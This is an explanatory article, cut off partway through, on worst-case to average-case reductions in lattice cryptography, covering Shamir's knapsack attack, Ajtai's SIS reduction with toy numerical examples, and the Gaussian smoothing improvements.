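# Worst-case to average-case reductions in lattice cryptography

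## Lattices, worst-case hardness and average-case hardness

Lattice cryptography builds encryption, digital signatures and hash functions from lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. Its schemes are secure only if certain problems about these grids are hard, meaning that no computer can solve them in a feasible time. Much of the field's theory rests on two theorems. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that anyone who can solve random instances of one problem can also solve every instance of another problem, which concerns short vectors in lattices. In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for a problem that supports public-key encryption. Theorems of this form are called worst-case to average-case reductions.

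Worst-case to average-case reductions address a problem that arises throughout cryptography. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, usually calls a problem hard if every efficient algorithm fails on at least some inputs. This doesn't guarantee that a key drawn at random by a user's computer is hard to break, because the hard inputs might be so rare that no user ever gets one.

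### Hard problems with easy keys

Factoring shows the difficulty in its mildest form. In RSA, a long-established public-key system, each user publishes a large number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the user's messages. Many numbers are easy to factor. Half of all whole numbers are even, so they are divisible by 2. Some numbers without small factors are also easy. For example, 8,051 equals 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

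Even if someone proved that no efficient algorithm factors every number, RSA users would have no guarantee that their own keys are hard to factor, as Cai and Cusick (1999) point out in *A Lattice-Based Public-Key Cryptosystem*. The proof would protect a user who could find the hardest N to factor, but Ajtai (1998) observes in *Worst-Case Complexity, Average-Case Complexity and Lattice Problems* that the user has no way of knowing which N that is. In practice, the user's computer picks two random primes and avoids pairs known to be weak. RSA therefore depends on an assumption about one particular distribution of numbers, which someone had to choose. Regev asks in *Lattice-based Cryptography* whether there are numbers besides even ones that designers should avoid but don't know about.

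That worry has stayed mostly theoretical for RSA, but it came true for the knapsack cryptosystems. In the knapsack problem, you are given a list of whole numbers, called weights, and a target, and you must find which weights add up to the target. The general problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), and in 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a public-key system on it. Odlyzko describes the system in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. The receiver starts with secret weights that each exceed the sum of all the earlier ones, say 2, 3, 7 and 15. Such a knapsack is easy to solve by working down from the largest weight. The receiver then disguises it by multiplying every weight by a secret number and keeping the remainder modulo another secret number. With multiplier 12 and modulus 31, the public weights become 24, 5,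 22 and 25.

To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits the sum, 71. The receiver multiplies 71 by 13 modulo 31, which undoes the multiplication by 12, and gets 24. This can only be 15 + 7 + 2, so the receiver recovers 1, 0, 1, 1. An eavesdropper sees only the public weights and the 71. With about a hundred weights, the best general method for knapsacks takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, which looked safe enough in the 1970s.

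In 1982 Adi Shamir broke it without solving the general problem at all. Write M for the secret modulus and U for the number that undoes the secret multiplication (31 and 13 in the example). Every public weight a comes from some secret weight b, and the two satisfy aU − kM = b for some whole number k. Dividing by aM gives

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

For the smallest secret weights, the right-hand side is around 2⁻³ⁿ when there are n weights of the size that Merkle and Hellman suggested. So several fractions with known denominators are all very close to the same unknown number U/M. Numbers picked at random almost never have this property, and Shamir found that an efficient algorithm can use it to recover the numerators k. With these numerators, an attacker can compute a ratio close enough to U/M to decrypt everything.

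Lagarias, in *Performance Analysis of Shamir's Attack on the Basic Merkle-Hellman Knapsack Cryptosystem*, proved that a version of the attack breaks at least a fraction 1 − c/n of keys as the number of weights n grows, where c is a constant that depends on how much longer the ciphertext is than the message. The share of breakable keys therefore approaches one as keys get larger. This does not contradict the NP-hardness of the general knapsack problem, because Merkle and Hellman's keys came from a subset of instances that are easy. Odlyzko also describes attacks on knapsacks with very large weights that assume no hidden structure, so many undisguised instances were easy too.

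One of those attacks converts the knapsack into a lattice and looks for a short vector in it. According to Micciancio (2015), in *Historical talk on lattice-based cryptography*, cryptographers usually used lattices to break systems before 1996, when Ajtai's theorem marked the turn to building systems with them.

### Lattices and their short vectors

A set of n linearly independent vectors in n-dimensional space generates a lattice, which consists of all sums of integer multiples of those vectors. Linearly independent means that none of the vectors is a combination of the others. The vectors form a basis of the lattice, and n is its dimension.

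The vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 3) generate a lattice that contains (1, 4), (3, −2), (0, 7) and infinitely many other points. They are a good basis because they are short (lengths about 2.24 and 3.16) and nearly at right angles. The vectors (2, 29) and (1, 18) generate the same lattice, but they are a bad basis because they are long and almost parallel.

It isn't obvious that the two pairs give the same points, but it is easy to check. The long vectors are combinations of the short ones:

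(2, 29) = 5·(2, 1) + 8·(−1, 3)

(1, 18) = 3·(2, 1) + 5·(−1, 3)

and the short ones are whole-number combinations of the long ones, for instance (2, 1) = 5·(2, 29) − 8·(1, 18). This works because the coefficients satisfy 5·5 − 8·3 = 1. Micciancio and Regev (2008), in a chapter also titled *Lattice-based Cryptography*, give the general rule: two bases generate the same lattice exactly when a whole-number matrix with determinant 1 or −1 turns one into the other. There are infinitely many such matrices, so every lattice of dimension two or more has infinitely many bases, most of them dreadful.

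The input to each computational problem is an arbitrary basis, typically a bad one, and the task concerns short lattice vectors. The length of the shortest non-zero lattice vector is written λ₁, and λₙ is the smallest length within which there are n linearly independent lattice vectors. In the example, λ₁ is √5, about 2.24, and λ₂ is √10, about 3.16. The definitions below follow Peikert's *A Decade of Lattice Cryptography* (2016).

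| Problem | Task, given any basis of the lattice | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| SVP (shortest vector problem) | Find a non-zero lattice vector of length λ₁ | (2, 1) or its negative |
| SVP with factor γ | Find a non-zero lattice vector of length at most γ·λ₁ | With γ = 2, also (−1, 3), (3, −2) or (1, 4) |
| GapSVP with factor γ | Decide whether λ₁ is at most 1 or greater than γ | With γ = 2, "greater", since 2.24 > 2 |
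| SIVP (shortest independent vectors problem) with factor γ | Find n linearly independent lattice vectors, each of length at most γ·λₙ | With γ = 1, (2, 1) and (−1, 3) |

The approximation factor γ sets how much longer than the optimum an answer may be, so a larger γ makes a problem easier. GapSVP inputs come with a promise that λ₁ does not lie between 1 and γ, and this promise matters for the later proofs. With γ = 3, the example lattice breaks the promise, so a solver may return either answer.

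The security proofs start from GapSVP and SIVP, although SVP is the most natural problem in the table. Peikert notes that nobody had proved a cryptosystem secure from the worst-case hardness of the search problem SVP with factor γ. The 2020 Berkeley lecture notes *Lattices, Learning with Errors and Post-Quantum Cryptography* still list a reduction from SVP to Ajtai's random problem among the open questions.

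In two dimensions, none of this is difficult. Starting from the bad basis, keep subtracting multiples of the shorter vector from the longer:

- (2, 29) − (1, 18) = (1, 11)
- (1, 18) − (1, 11) = (0, 7)
- (1, 11) − 2·(0, 7) = (1, −3)
- (0, 7) + 2·(1, −3) = (2, 1)

Four steps recover the good basis, up to a sign. Cryptography uses hundreds of dimensions, where it is hard to see which vector to subtract from which. The most widely known efficient method, the LLL algorithm (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász, 1982), works in any dimension, but its guaranteed approximation factor grows exponentially with n. Lattice cryptography mostly needs the problems to be hard for factors that grow like a fixed power of n. Stehlé reports in *Introduction to lattice cryptography* (2022) that all known algorithms for those factors, including quantum ones, take exponential time.

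Regev's theorem also requires the dual of a lattice, which is the set of vectors whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. (The inner product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results.) In one dimension, the dual of the multiples of k is the multiples of 1/k, so a sparse lattice has a dense dual and vice versa. For the example lattice, (3/7, 1/7) and (−1/7, 2/7) form a basis of the dual. The first has inner product 1 with (2, 1) and 0 with (−1, 3), and the second has inner products 0 and 1, so each has a whole-number inner product with every whole-number combination of (2, 1) and (−1, 3).

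### Which way a reduction runs

An instance of a problem is a single input, such as a number to factor or a lattice basis. A problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves every instance. It is hard on average, for a stated distribution, if no efficient algorithm solves more than a negligible share of the instances drawn from that distribution. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, and a share is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every further power. An efficient attacker who breaks even one random key in n³ therefore refutes average-case hardness.

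If a problem is hard on average, it is also hard in the worst case, because an algorithm that solves every instance also solves random ones. The converse can fail. If NP-hard problems are hard in the worst case, subset sum is an example, because it is NP-hard but the instances used as Merkle–Hellman keys can be solved efficiently.

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that solves A using a solver for B, called an oracle. The oracle is assumed to exist, and the procedure uses it as a black box. In the lattice theorems, A is a problem such as SIVP on an arbitrary lattice, and B is a problem on random instances. The procedure generates random instances of B from the given lattice, passes them to the oracle and combines the answers into short vectors of that lattice.

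A worst-case to average-case reduction converts an attack on random instances into an algorithm for all instances. If no such algorithm exists, neither does the attack, so worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Ajtai's reduction assumes an algorithm that finds a short vector in a random lattice of a certain class with probability one half. It produces an algorithm that, for every n-dimensional lattice, estimates λ₁ and finds a basis close to the shortest possible, both to within a fixed power of n, with an exponentially small chance of failure. A success probability of 1/nᶜ, for any constant c, is also enough, and increases the running time by a factor of at most nᶜ.

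For any one problem, assuming that every efficient algorithm fails on some instances is weaker, and therefore safer, than assuming that every efficient algorithm fails on nearly all random instances. Refuting the weaker assumption would take an algorithm that works on every lattice. The comparison changes when A and B are different problems and the hardness of A implies the hardness of B. B might then be hard even if A were not, so assuming only that B is hard is the weaker assumption. The theorem's advantage in this case is that we don't have to trust somebody's choice of distribution. Ajtai also argues from history that mathematicians have worked on some worst-case problems for centuries and that those problems are simple to state, whereas average-case problems have been studied for only a few decades and have many parameters.

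Micciancio and Regev conclude that the guarantee rules out a fundamental flaw in the design, so attacks are likely to succeed only when the parameters are small. Merkle and Hellman's cryptosystem had no such guarantee, and Shamir's attack exploited the kind of flaw that the guarantee excludes. The worst-case hardness itself remains an assumption. Ajtai acknowledges that there are no methods for proving such problems hard, and he treats their hardness as an axiom.

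### The discrete logarithm, and where its reduction stops

The simplest worst-case to average-case reduction is older than lattice cryptography and concerns discrete logarithms. Let p be a prime and g a number. The powers of g modulo p are their remainders on division by p, and the discrete logarithm of h is the exponent i for which gⁱ leaves remainder h. With p = 23 and g = 5, the powers begin 5, 2, 10, 4, 20 and run through all 22 non-zero remainders before they repeat.

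A logarithm solver that works only on random inputs may well fail on a specific input such as 21.

1. Pick a random exponent, say 7, and compute 5⁷, which is 17 modulo 23.
2. Multiply: 21 × 17 = 357, which is 12 modulo 23.
3. Give the solver 12. It returns 20, because 5²⁰ is 12 modulo 23.
4. Subtract the 7 again: 20 − 7 = 13.

And 5¹³ is indeed 21 modulo 23. If the subtraction gives a negative number, add 22, since the powers repeat after 22 steps.

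The whole argument depends on the second step. Whatever number you start from, multiplying it by a random power of 5 gives each of the 22 remainders with equal probability. The input to the solver therefore carries no trace of 21, and the solver cannot be good at random inputs and bad at yours. Suppose that it succeeds on only 1% of inputs. You try again with a fresh exponent and check each reply by computing the power, and after 500 attempts the chance that all of them have failed is below 1%. When a reduction turns an instance into random instances of the same problem like this, it is a random self-reduction. (Micciancio gives a variant that randomises g as well as h.)

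The lecture notes describe two seemingly conflicting requirements for every worst-case to average-case reduction. The random instance must contain no information about the original, yet its solution must help solve the original. Here the exponent 7 meets both requirements because it is the only link between 12 and 21, and the person running the reduction keeps it secret from the solver. Ajtai's reduction uses secret random vectors in the same way.

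Micciancio said in his talk that audiences often ask whether cryptography already has what Ajtai proved. It doesn't, because the reduction works, in Peikert's words, "only within a fixed group", meaning the set of remainders together with the rule for combining them. The reduction shows that random inputs for a given p and g are as hard as the hardest input for the same p and g, but if the group is weak, even the hardest input is easy.

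In some groups, finding i is easy even though the problem has a perfect random self-reduction. One example is the remainders modulo 22 under addition, where the "i-th power" of 5 is 5 × i. As Micciancio points out, this is mathematically the same group as before with the elements renamed. The same trick works in it, since we can add a random multiple of 5, call the solver and subtract. But finding i now takes only one division modulo 22.

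The designer must therefore still choose the group, and the reduction doesn't help. Peikert notes that the difficulty appears to vary widely between types of group, such as remainders modulo a prime and groups built from elliptic curves. There are also exponentially many primes of a given length, and a designer who picks p at random is assuming that random primes give hard groups, which is another average-case assumption. Nobody knows how to convert a discrete logarithm modulo one prime into one modulo a longer prime, so there is no proof that longer primes are harder.

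The worst case in the lattice theorems covers every lattice of dimension n, so a successful attack on the random problem would yield an algorithm for all of them. A designer therefore doesn't have to choose a special family of lattices for the worst-case problem and hope that it is hard. Different dimensions can also be compared. Adding a very long basis vector, orthogonal to the rest, to an n-dimensional lattice gives an (n + 1)-dimensional lattice with the same short vectors, so an SVP solver for dimension n + 1 also handles dimension n. The comparison is slightly less direct for the approximate problems, because the factor γ that the theorems allow grows with the dimension.

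## Ajtai's reduction from any lattice to random linear equations

The random problem in Ajtai's theorem is to solve linear equations modulo a whole number q. The only unusual requirement is that the solution must be short. Cryptographers call this the short integer solution problem, or SIS.

An SIS instance is a matrix A with n rows and m columns, whose entries are independent random numbers from 0 to q − 1. The task is to find a short, nonzero vector x of m integers such that Ax = 0 modulo q. If every entry of x is −1, 0 or 1, then adding some columns of A and subtracting others gives zero modulo q in every row.

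An example with two rows, four columns and q = 11 has the columns (3, 7), (9, 2), (1, 9) and (10, 2). Adding the first two columns and subtracting the third gives (11, 0), which is zero modulo 11, so x = (1, 1, −1, 0) is a solution. Another is (0, 0, 1, 1), because the last two columns add up to (11, 11).

Without the length limit, SIS would be easy to solve at any size. If we set the last two entries of x to, say, 4 and 1, two equations in two unknowns remain, and elimination gives x = (8, 8, 4, 1). Each of the 121 choices for the last two entries gives one solution, but few of these solutions are short, and elimination doesn't show which choices give them.

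### Solutions that exist but are hard to find

Seven columns guarantee a short solution, although four don't. You can include each column in a sum or leave it out, which makes 2⁷ = 128 possible selections. Each sum modulo 11 is a pair of numbers from 0 to 10, so there are only 11² = 121 possible sums, and at least two selections must have the same one. Subtracting one of these selections from the other gives a non-zero x whose entries are all −1, 0 or 1 and for which Ax = 0 modulo 11.

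The same counting argument works whenever 2ᵐ > qⁿ, that is, when m > n·log₂ q. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi (1996) give m = n² and q = n⁷ as an example of suitable sizes in *Collision-Free Hashing from Lattice Problems*. For n = 100, this means 10,000 columns, although 4,651 would be enough.

The argument proves that two selections collide but doesn't identify them. In the toy case you can list all 128 sums by hand, but with 4,651 columns there are 2⁴⁶⁵¹ sums. This doesn't prove that SIS is hard, since a cleverer method might avoid listing them. The evidence that no efficient method exists comes from Ajtai's theorem.

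SIS is itself a lattice problem. The solutions of Ax = 0 modulo q form a lattice in m dimensions, because the sum of two solutions is also a solution, as is any whole-number multiple of one. A random matrix A therefore defines a random lattice, and solving SIS means finding a short vector in it.

### The theorem

Ajtai takes q to be a fixed power of n, and m to be a constant times n·log n. The solver must find a non-zero solution of length at most n with probability at least one half. With such a solver, one can estimate λ₁ of any n-dimensional lattice and find a basis whose longest vector is as short as possible, both to within a factor of a fixed power of n. One can also find the shortest non-zero vector exactly, provided that every lattice vector up to a fixed power of n times as long is parallel to it.

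The theorem still holds, with different constants, if the solver's answers are longer than n but shorter than some larger fixed power of n.

The random lattice has m dimensions and the arbitrary one has n, so Ajtai's reduction is not a random self-reduction like the one for discrete logarithms.

Most of the proof is devoted to finding the short basis. According to Cai's *Some Recent Progress on the Complexity of Lattice Problems*, the other two guarantees follow from it through the dual lattice. To bound λ₁ from below, take n linearly independent dual vectors, the longest of length D, and let v be a shortest non-zero vector of the original lattice. Since v can't be perpendicular to all n dual vectors, it has a non-zero inner product with at least one of them. That inner product is an integer, so its absolute value is at least 1, and it can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths.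 Hence v has length at least 1/D.

The dual basis from the previous section, (3/7, 1/7) and (−1/7, 2/7), has D ≈ 0.452, so λ₁ is at least 1/D ≈ 2.21. The true value is 2.24. Someone who can find short independent vectors in every lattice can find them in the dual and estimate λ₁ this way. *Average-case Hardness* (Regev and Verbin, 2004) uses a theorem of Banaszczyk to show that going through the dual worsens the approximation by at most an extra factor of n.

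### From long lattice vectors to shorter ones

Suppose you have a basis of an n-dimensional lattice and n independent lattice vectors, the longest of length S. At the start, the n vectors can be the basis vectors. The reduction uses an SIS solver to produce a lattice vector no longer than S/2, which replaces the longest one. The steps below follow the proof sketch by Goldreich and colleagues. The numbers come from the two-dimensional lattice in the previous section with its bad basis, (2, 29) and (1, 18), so S is about 29.

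The reduction builds a box from a cube with sides of length n³S. It writes each side as a combination of the n given lattice vectors and rounds the coefficients to whole numbers, so the rounded sides are also lattice vectors. Rounding changes each side by at most nS/2, which is small compared with n³S, so the box they span is almost a cube. With a much smaller cube, rounding could make the box so lopsided that the later counting fails.

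In the example no rounding is necessary, because (70, 0) is exactly 180·(2, 29) − 290·(1, 18), and (0, 70) is 20·(1, 18) − 10·(2, 29). The box is a square with side 70. (The recipe would ask for about 233, but the smaller square is easier to follow.)

The reduction divides every side into q equal parts, which gives qⁿ cells. Each cell has an address consisting of n numbers from 0 to q − 1. With q = 11, the square has 121 cells with sides of about 6.36.

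**Pick random lattice points.** Add up the basis vectors with very large random whole-number coefficients, then subtract whole multiples of the box's sides until the point lies inside the box. Everything you add or subtract is a lattice vector, so the result is too. If the coefficients come from a large enough range, every lattice point in the box is almost equally likely. With too small a range, some points would turn up more often than others. Do this m times. Say the four points are

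(23, 50), (58, 15), (10, 61) and (68, 13).

The first lies in the cell with address (3, 7), since 23 is between 3 and 4 cell widths and 50 is between 7 and 8. The other addresses are (9, 2), (1, 9) and (10, 2). The four addresses are the columns of the toy SIS instance.

The reduction calls the solver with only the addresses, as the matrix A. The solver may well fail, since the theorem assumes it succeeds only half the time. The reduction checks the answer by multiplying it by A, and draws new points if the answer is wrong. Suppose the solver returns (1, 1, −1, 0).

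**Combine the points.** Apply the same coefficients to the lattice points themselves:

(23, 50) + (58, 15) − (10, 61) = (71, 4).

This is very close to the corner (70, 0) of the square. The corner is also a lattice point, so subtracting it gives (1, 4), a lattice vector of length 4.1 that can replace (2, 29).

The sum had to land near a corner. Each random point equals the lower-left corner of its cell plus an offset within the cell. Across the square, the cell corners of the three points lie at 3, 9 and 1 elevenths of the side, and 3 + 9 − 1 = 11, which is one whole side. Up the square, they lie at 7, 2 and 9 elevenths, and 7 + 2 − 9 = 0. For any SIS solution, the cell corners combine into whole sides of the box, which are lattice vectors that you can subtract. This leaves only the offsets, and each offset is no larger than a cell.

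The length of the new vector therefore depends on how fine the cells are. If q is at least 2n⁴m, each offset has length at most S/(2m), so m of them together have length at most S/2. The example would need q to be at least 128 for this guarantee, but its vector was short even with q = 11.

Repeating this replacement n times makes the whole set at most half as long as before. The output of the LLL algorithm is too long by a factor exponential in n, so starting from it takes on the order of n halvings, or about n² calls to a solver that always succeeds. Goldreich and colleagues get the same estimate when q is twice the minimum that their proof allows. As q approaches that minimum, each call shortens the vector less, and the number of calls needed grows without limit.

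### Where the shortening stops

The cells have to be small compared with S, or the new vector won't be short. They also have to be large compared with the lattice spacing, so that every cell contains roughly the same number of lattice points. Otherwise some addresses would come up much more often than others, A would no longer look like a uniformly random matrix, and the solver's chance of success on it would be unknown.

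The box and its cells shrink along with S. Eventually the cells become too small for the second requirement, and the procedure may stop producing shorter vectors. But this can happen only when S is already within a fixed power of n of the best possible length, and then you have solved SIVP for that factor. You don't need to know the best length in advance. If the solver normally succeeds half the time and has failed a hundred times in a row, you can be confident that S is short enough.

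The final vectors may not be a basis. In the example, (1, 4) and (1, 18) are independent, yet no whole-number combination of them gives (2, 1). This is easy to fix. In *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis Problem*, Ajtai recalls from his 1996 paper that one can turn independent lattice vectors into a basis while making them at most n times longer.

The two requirements on the cells also determine the reduction's approximation factor. A larger q means finer cells, so the shortening stops earlier and the final vectors are longer. Goldreich and colleagues get a factor of q·n⁶ for SIVP, which is n¹³ when q = n⁷. This is a fixed power of n, as the theorem requires, but at n = 100 it equals 10²⁶. LLL already guarantees a factor of roughly 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, in that dimension, so an SIS solver would gain us nothing there. With these parameters, the reduction only starts to improve on LLL's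 guarantee at around n = 200. Later proofs, which use Gaussian noise instead of boxes, reduce the factor to roughly n.

### Why the solver cannot tell lattices apart

The proof needs the addresses to be almost uniform for every lattice. In the example, the square contains 700 lattice points, about 5.8 per cell, and the four cells we used contain 5, 6, 5 and 6. A random lattice point is therefore slightly more likely to land in some cells than in others. In the real reduction, the cells are much larger relative to the lattice's spacing, so these differences are very small. Cai calls this "intuitively quite plausible", but says the technical details are not straightforward.

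The whole matrix must be nearly uniform, not just each column, because the solver's success rate is measured over whole matrices. Since the points are independent, the matrix's distance from uniform is at most the sum of the columns' distances. Regev and Verbin use this argument in their version of the proof, where the matrix is at most m times as far from uniform as a single column, which is still negligible. A solver that works on half of all uniformly random matrices must then work on almost half of those that the reduction generates.

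According to Cai, Ajtai's guiding idea for the proof was that from sufficiently far away "all lattices tend to look more alike". Two very different lattices lead to matrices with almost the same distribution, so no test on the matrix could reliably tell which lattice it came from, however much computing time it used. A solver that works for ordinary lattices therefore can't fail only on some rare, awkward one, because its input doesn't contain the information needed to recognise that lattice, and so success on average turns into success on every lattice.

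The reduction can still fail. Suppose the first three points had been (21, 49), (61, 13) and (12, 62). They lie in the same three cells as before, so the solver gets the same matrix and may return the same answer. But the combination is now (70, 0), and subtracting the corner leaves the zero vector, which is useless. A new vector would also be useless if it were a combination of the ones we are keeping.

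The proof assumes nothing about how the SIS solver works, so it has to rule out a solver that always gives correct answers and yet makes the reduction produce only useless vectors. The same secrecy helps again, because the solver gets the addresses but not the exact points, so its answer can't depend on where in their cells the points lie. We can therefore treat the exact points as if they were chosen after the solver replied. Regev and Verbin do this explicitly by analysing a second procedure that draws the points last and has exactly the same output distribution as the real one.

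We can hold all the points fixed except one that has a non-zero coefficient in the answer, and let that one vary over the lattice points in its cell. In the example, the cell (3, 7) contains five lattice points. With (61, 13) and (12, 62) fixed, only one of the five gives the zero vector, and the other four give short vectors that are independent of (1, 18). In n dimensions, the useless outcomes all correspond to points on a single hyperplane, a flat slice through the cell with one dimension fewer. When the cell is much larger than the lattice's spacing, this slice contains only a very small share of the cell's lattice points, and no solver can force a useless outcome.

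### One-way functions and hashing

For a fixed random matrix A, the function takes a string of m bits as the vector x and outputs Ax modulo q, which is the sum modulo q of the columns where the string has a 1. Ajtai used this as a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. An inverter succeeds if it finds any string with the right output, even if it isn't the original one.

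An inverter can be used to break SIS. Suppose we pick a random string x, compute Ax, and run the inverter to get a string x′ with the same output. With n = 100, m = 10,000 and q = 10¹⁴, there are on average 2⁵³⁴⁹ strings for each output. The inverter cannot distinguish x from the other strings with the same output, so x′ is almost certainly different from x. Then x − x′ has entries −1, 0 and 1, and A(x − x′) = 0, so it is an SIS solution. By Ajtai's theorem, the inverter could then be used to find short bases in every lattice.

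Goldreich and colleagues noticed that essentially the same function has the stronger property of being a collision-resistant hash function. This means that nobody can feasibly find two different strings with the same output, even when free to choose both. Many such pairs must exist, because the function turns m bits into about n·log₂ q bits, compressing 10,000 bits to about 4,651 in the example. Collision resistance matters for digital signatures because people usually sign a document's short hash instead of the document itself. Someone who finds two documents with the same hash can get a signature on one and attach it to the other.

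In the toy case, the strings 1100 and 0010 collide, since (3, 7) + (9, 2) is (12, 9), which is (1, 9) modulo 11. Subtracting them gives (1, 1, −1, 0), the SIS solution from before. Subtracting the two strings in any collision gives an SIS solution, so the whole security proof for the hash function consists of this step followed by Ajtai's theorem. The matrix is inconveniently large. With these parameters, it has a million entries of about 47 bits each, or nearly 6 megabytes.

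### Choosing the distribution

Cai and Cusick write that before 1996, designers could generate random instances of a problem and hope that these were as hard as the worst ones. For several NP-hard problems, random instances are not as hard. Ajtai's theorem gives designers a specific distribution to use, that of uniformly random matrices.

According to Cai, Ajtai's was the first worst-case to average-case reduction for a problem that is in NP and that researchers believe has no efficient algorithm. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Cai points out that the earlier reduction for quadratic residuosity, which asks whether a number is a square modulo N, works for one N at a time, just as the discrete logarithm reduction is confined to one group. The permanent, a relative of the determinant, also has a reduction, but the permanent isn't believed to be in NP.

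Some applications need a random instance together with a solution that only its creator knows. In Merkle and Hellman's knapsack system, the creator's secret left a pattern in the public weights, which Shamir's attack found. To plant a solution in an SIS instance, Ajtai instead draws all the columns except the last at random, chooses a random subset of them, and sets the last column to minus the subset's sum. With the columns (3, 7), (9, 2) and (1, 9), choosing the first two gives a sum of (1, 9) modulo 11, so the last column is (10, 2). This is the toy matrix again, with the planted solution (1, 1, 0, 1).

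With enough columns, the sum of a random selection of them is almost uniformly distributed. The distributions of matrices with and without a planted solution therefore differ by an exponentially small amount, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart. An efficient attack on planted matrices would work nearly as well on ordinary random ones, and by the theorem it would lead to an algorithm for every lattice. In 1999 Ajtai extended the method to plant an entire short basis, which he expected to be more useful for cryptographic protocols than a single short vector.

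## Gaussian noise and the size of the loss in the reduction

Ajtai's reduction finds vectors that can be longer than the shortest possible ones by the approximation factor γ, which measures how much the reduction loses. The reduction guarantees that SIS is hard only if SIVP with factor γ is hard in the worst case, and SIVP gets easier as γ grows.

Suppose somebody found an efficient algorithm for SIVP with factor n⁵. A theorem with γ = n⁸ would then guarantee nothing, although SIS might still be hard, while a theorem with γ = n would be unaffected. Lowering γ therefore doesn't change how hard SIS is, but it makes the guarantee depend on a safer assumption.

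Ajtai's original exponent for finding a short basis was 8. (The n¹³ in the previous section is larger because Goldreich and colleagues use a modulus as large as n⁷.) In 1997 Jin-Yi Cai and Ajay Nerurkar lowered the exponent to slightly more than 3.5. Their factor for estimating λ₁ was slightly more than n⁴, which Micciancio later reduced to about n³.

The next improvement came from Fourier analysis, which breaks a function down into waves. *New Lattice Based Cryptographic Constructions* (Regev, 2004) used it to describe Gaussian distributions around lattice points, and presented a cryptosystem based on lattices whose shortest vector is much shorter than any vector not parallel to it. The security proof of Ajtai and Dwork's earlier cryptosystem needed a gap of about n⁷ between the two lengths, while Regev's needed only n^1.5. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions Based on Gaussian Measures*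 (Micciancio and Regev, 2004; journal version 2007) applied Gaussian noise to Ajtai's reduction and reached a factor of n times a power of log n for both SIVP and GapSVP.

### Noise on the number line

Most of the loss in Ajtai's proof comes from its large cells, which make the addresses almost uniform but lead to long output vectors. Gaussian noise becomes uniform over a much shorter distance.

Take the whole numbers as a one-dimensional lattice, and draw a random number x with density proportional to exp(−πx²/s²). This is a bell curve around 0, and its width s is about 2.5 standard deviations. Now reduce x modulo 1, which means keeping only its position between two neighbouring whole numbers. The density of the result at position x is

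1 + 2·exp(−πs²)·cos(2πx) + 2·exp(−4πs²)·cos(4πx) + …

A uniform distribution would have density 1 everywhere, so the largest deviation is about 2·exp(−πs²).

| Width s | Largest deviation from uniform |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 7 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10¹² |

At s = 3, the standard deviation is only 1.2 times the lattice's spacing. A distribution with sharp edges generally has to be much wider to get as close to uniform modulo 1. If you pick a point uniformly from an interval of length L and reduce it modulo 1, some positions get one more contribution than others unless L is a whole number, and their densities differ by 1/L. Getting the difference down to 1 in 10¹² would take an interval 10¹² units long.

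### The smoothing parameter

The cosines in the formula are waves that repeat at every whole number. For a general lattice, the corresponding waves are cos(2π⟨w, x⟩), where w is a vector of the dual lattice and ⟨w, x⟩ is the inner product. They repeat at every lattice point because ⟨w, x⟩ is a whole number whenever x is a lattice point. After reduction modulo the lattice, Gaussian noise of width s contains the wave for w with weight exp(−πs²‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The zero vector contributes the constant 1, which is the uniform part, and the other dual vectors contribute the deviations from uniform.

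For a chosen error ε, Micciancio and Regev define the smoothing parameter η of a lattice as the smallest s at which the weights of the non-zero dual vectors add up to at most ε. With noise at least this wide, the probability of any event is within ε/2 of its probability under the uniform distribution.

Short dual vectors matter most because their weights shrink most slowly as s grows. In the two-dimensional example from the earlier sections, the shortest dual vectors are (−1/7, 2/7) and its negative, with length 0.319. At width s = 9.4, which is about three times λ₂, their two weights add up to about 10⁻¹², and the other weights are negligible.

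Micciancio and Regev prove that in n dimensions, η is at most λₙ times the square root of ln(2n(1 + 1/ε)). For n = 100 and ε = 5·10⁻¹⁴, this bound is about 6λₙ. Noise whose width s is a few times λₙ therefore hides the lattice almost completely.

### Where the factor of about n comes from

The improved reduction follows Ajtai's plan of repeatedly halving the length S of the longest vector in a set of n independent lattice vectors. In a simplified version, these vectors form the sides of the box, and each side is divided into q equal parts.

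1. Pick a random lattice point in the box, add a Gaussian noise vector xᵢ of width s, and subtract whole sides until the result yᵢ lies in the box again. Do this m times.
2. Give the solver the addresses of the cells that contain the points yᵢ. Suppose it returns a solution r with entries −1, 0 and 1.
3. Compute the sum of the vectors rᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ). Each yᵢ − xᵢ is a lattice vector, so the sum is too.

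If s is at least the smoothing parameter, each yᵢ is almost uniform over the volume of the box. All cells have the same volume, so the addresses are almost uniform too. The cells no longer need to contain similar numbers of lattice points, and the box no longer needs to be large or nearly cubic.

Let zᵢ be the corner of the cell that contains yᵢ. As in Ajtai's proof, the corners combine into whole sides of the box, which we can subtract. The remaining lattice vector is

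v = Σ rᵢ(yᵢ − zᵢ) − Σ rᵢxᵢ.

The first sum is the rounding term. Each offset yᵢ − zᵢ has length at most nS/q, because a cell has n sides of length at most S/q. The m offsets together have length at most mnS/q, and choosing q = 4mn limits this to S/4.

The second sum is the noise term. A noise vector has n coordinates, each with standard deviation about 0.4s, so its length is about 0.4s√n. Random vectors partly cancel when we add them, so the length of the sum grows with √m instead of m and is about 0.4s√(mn). The solver can't prevent this by choosing signs that align the noise vectors, because it isn't given the noise. Even yᵢ would reveal almost nothing about the direction of xᵢ.

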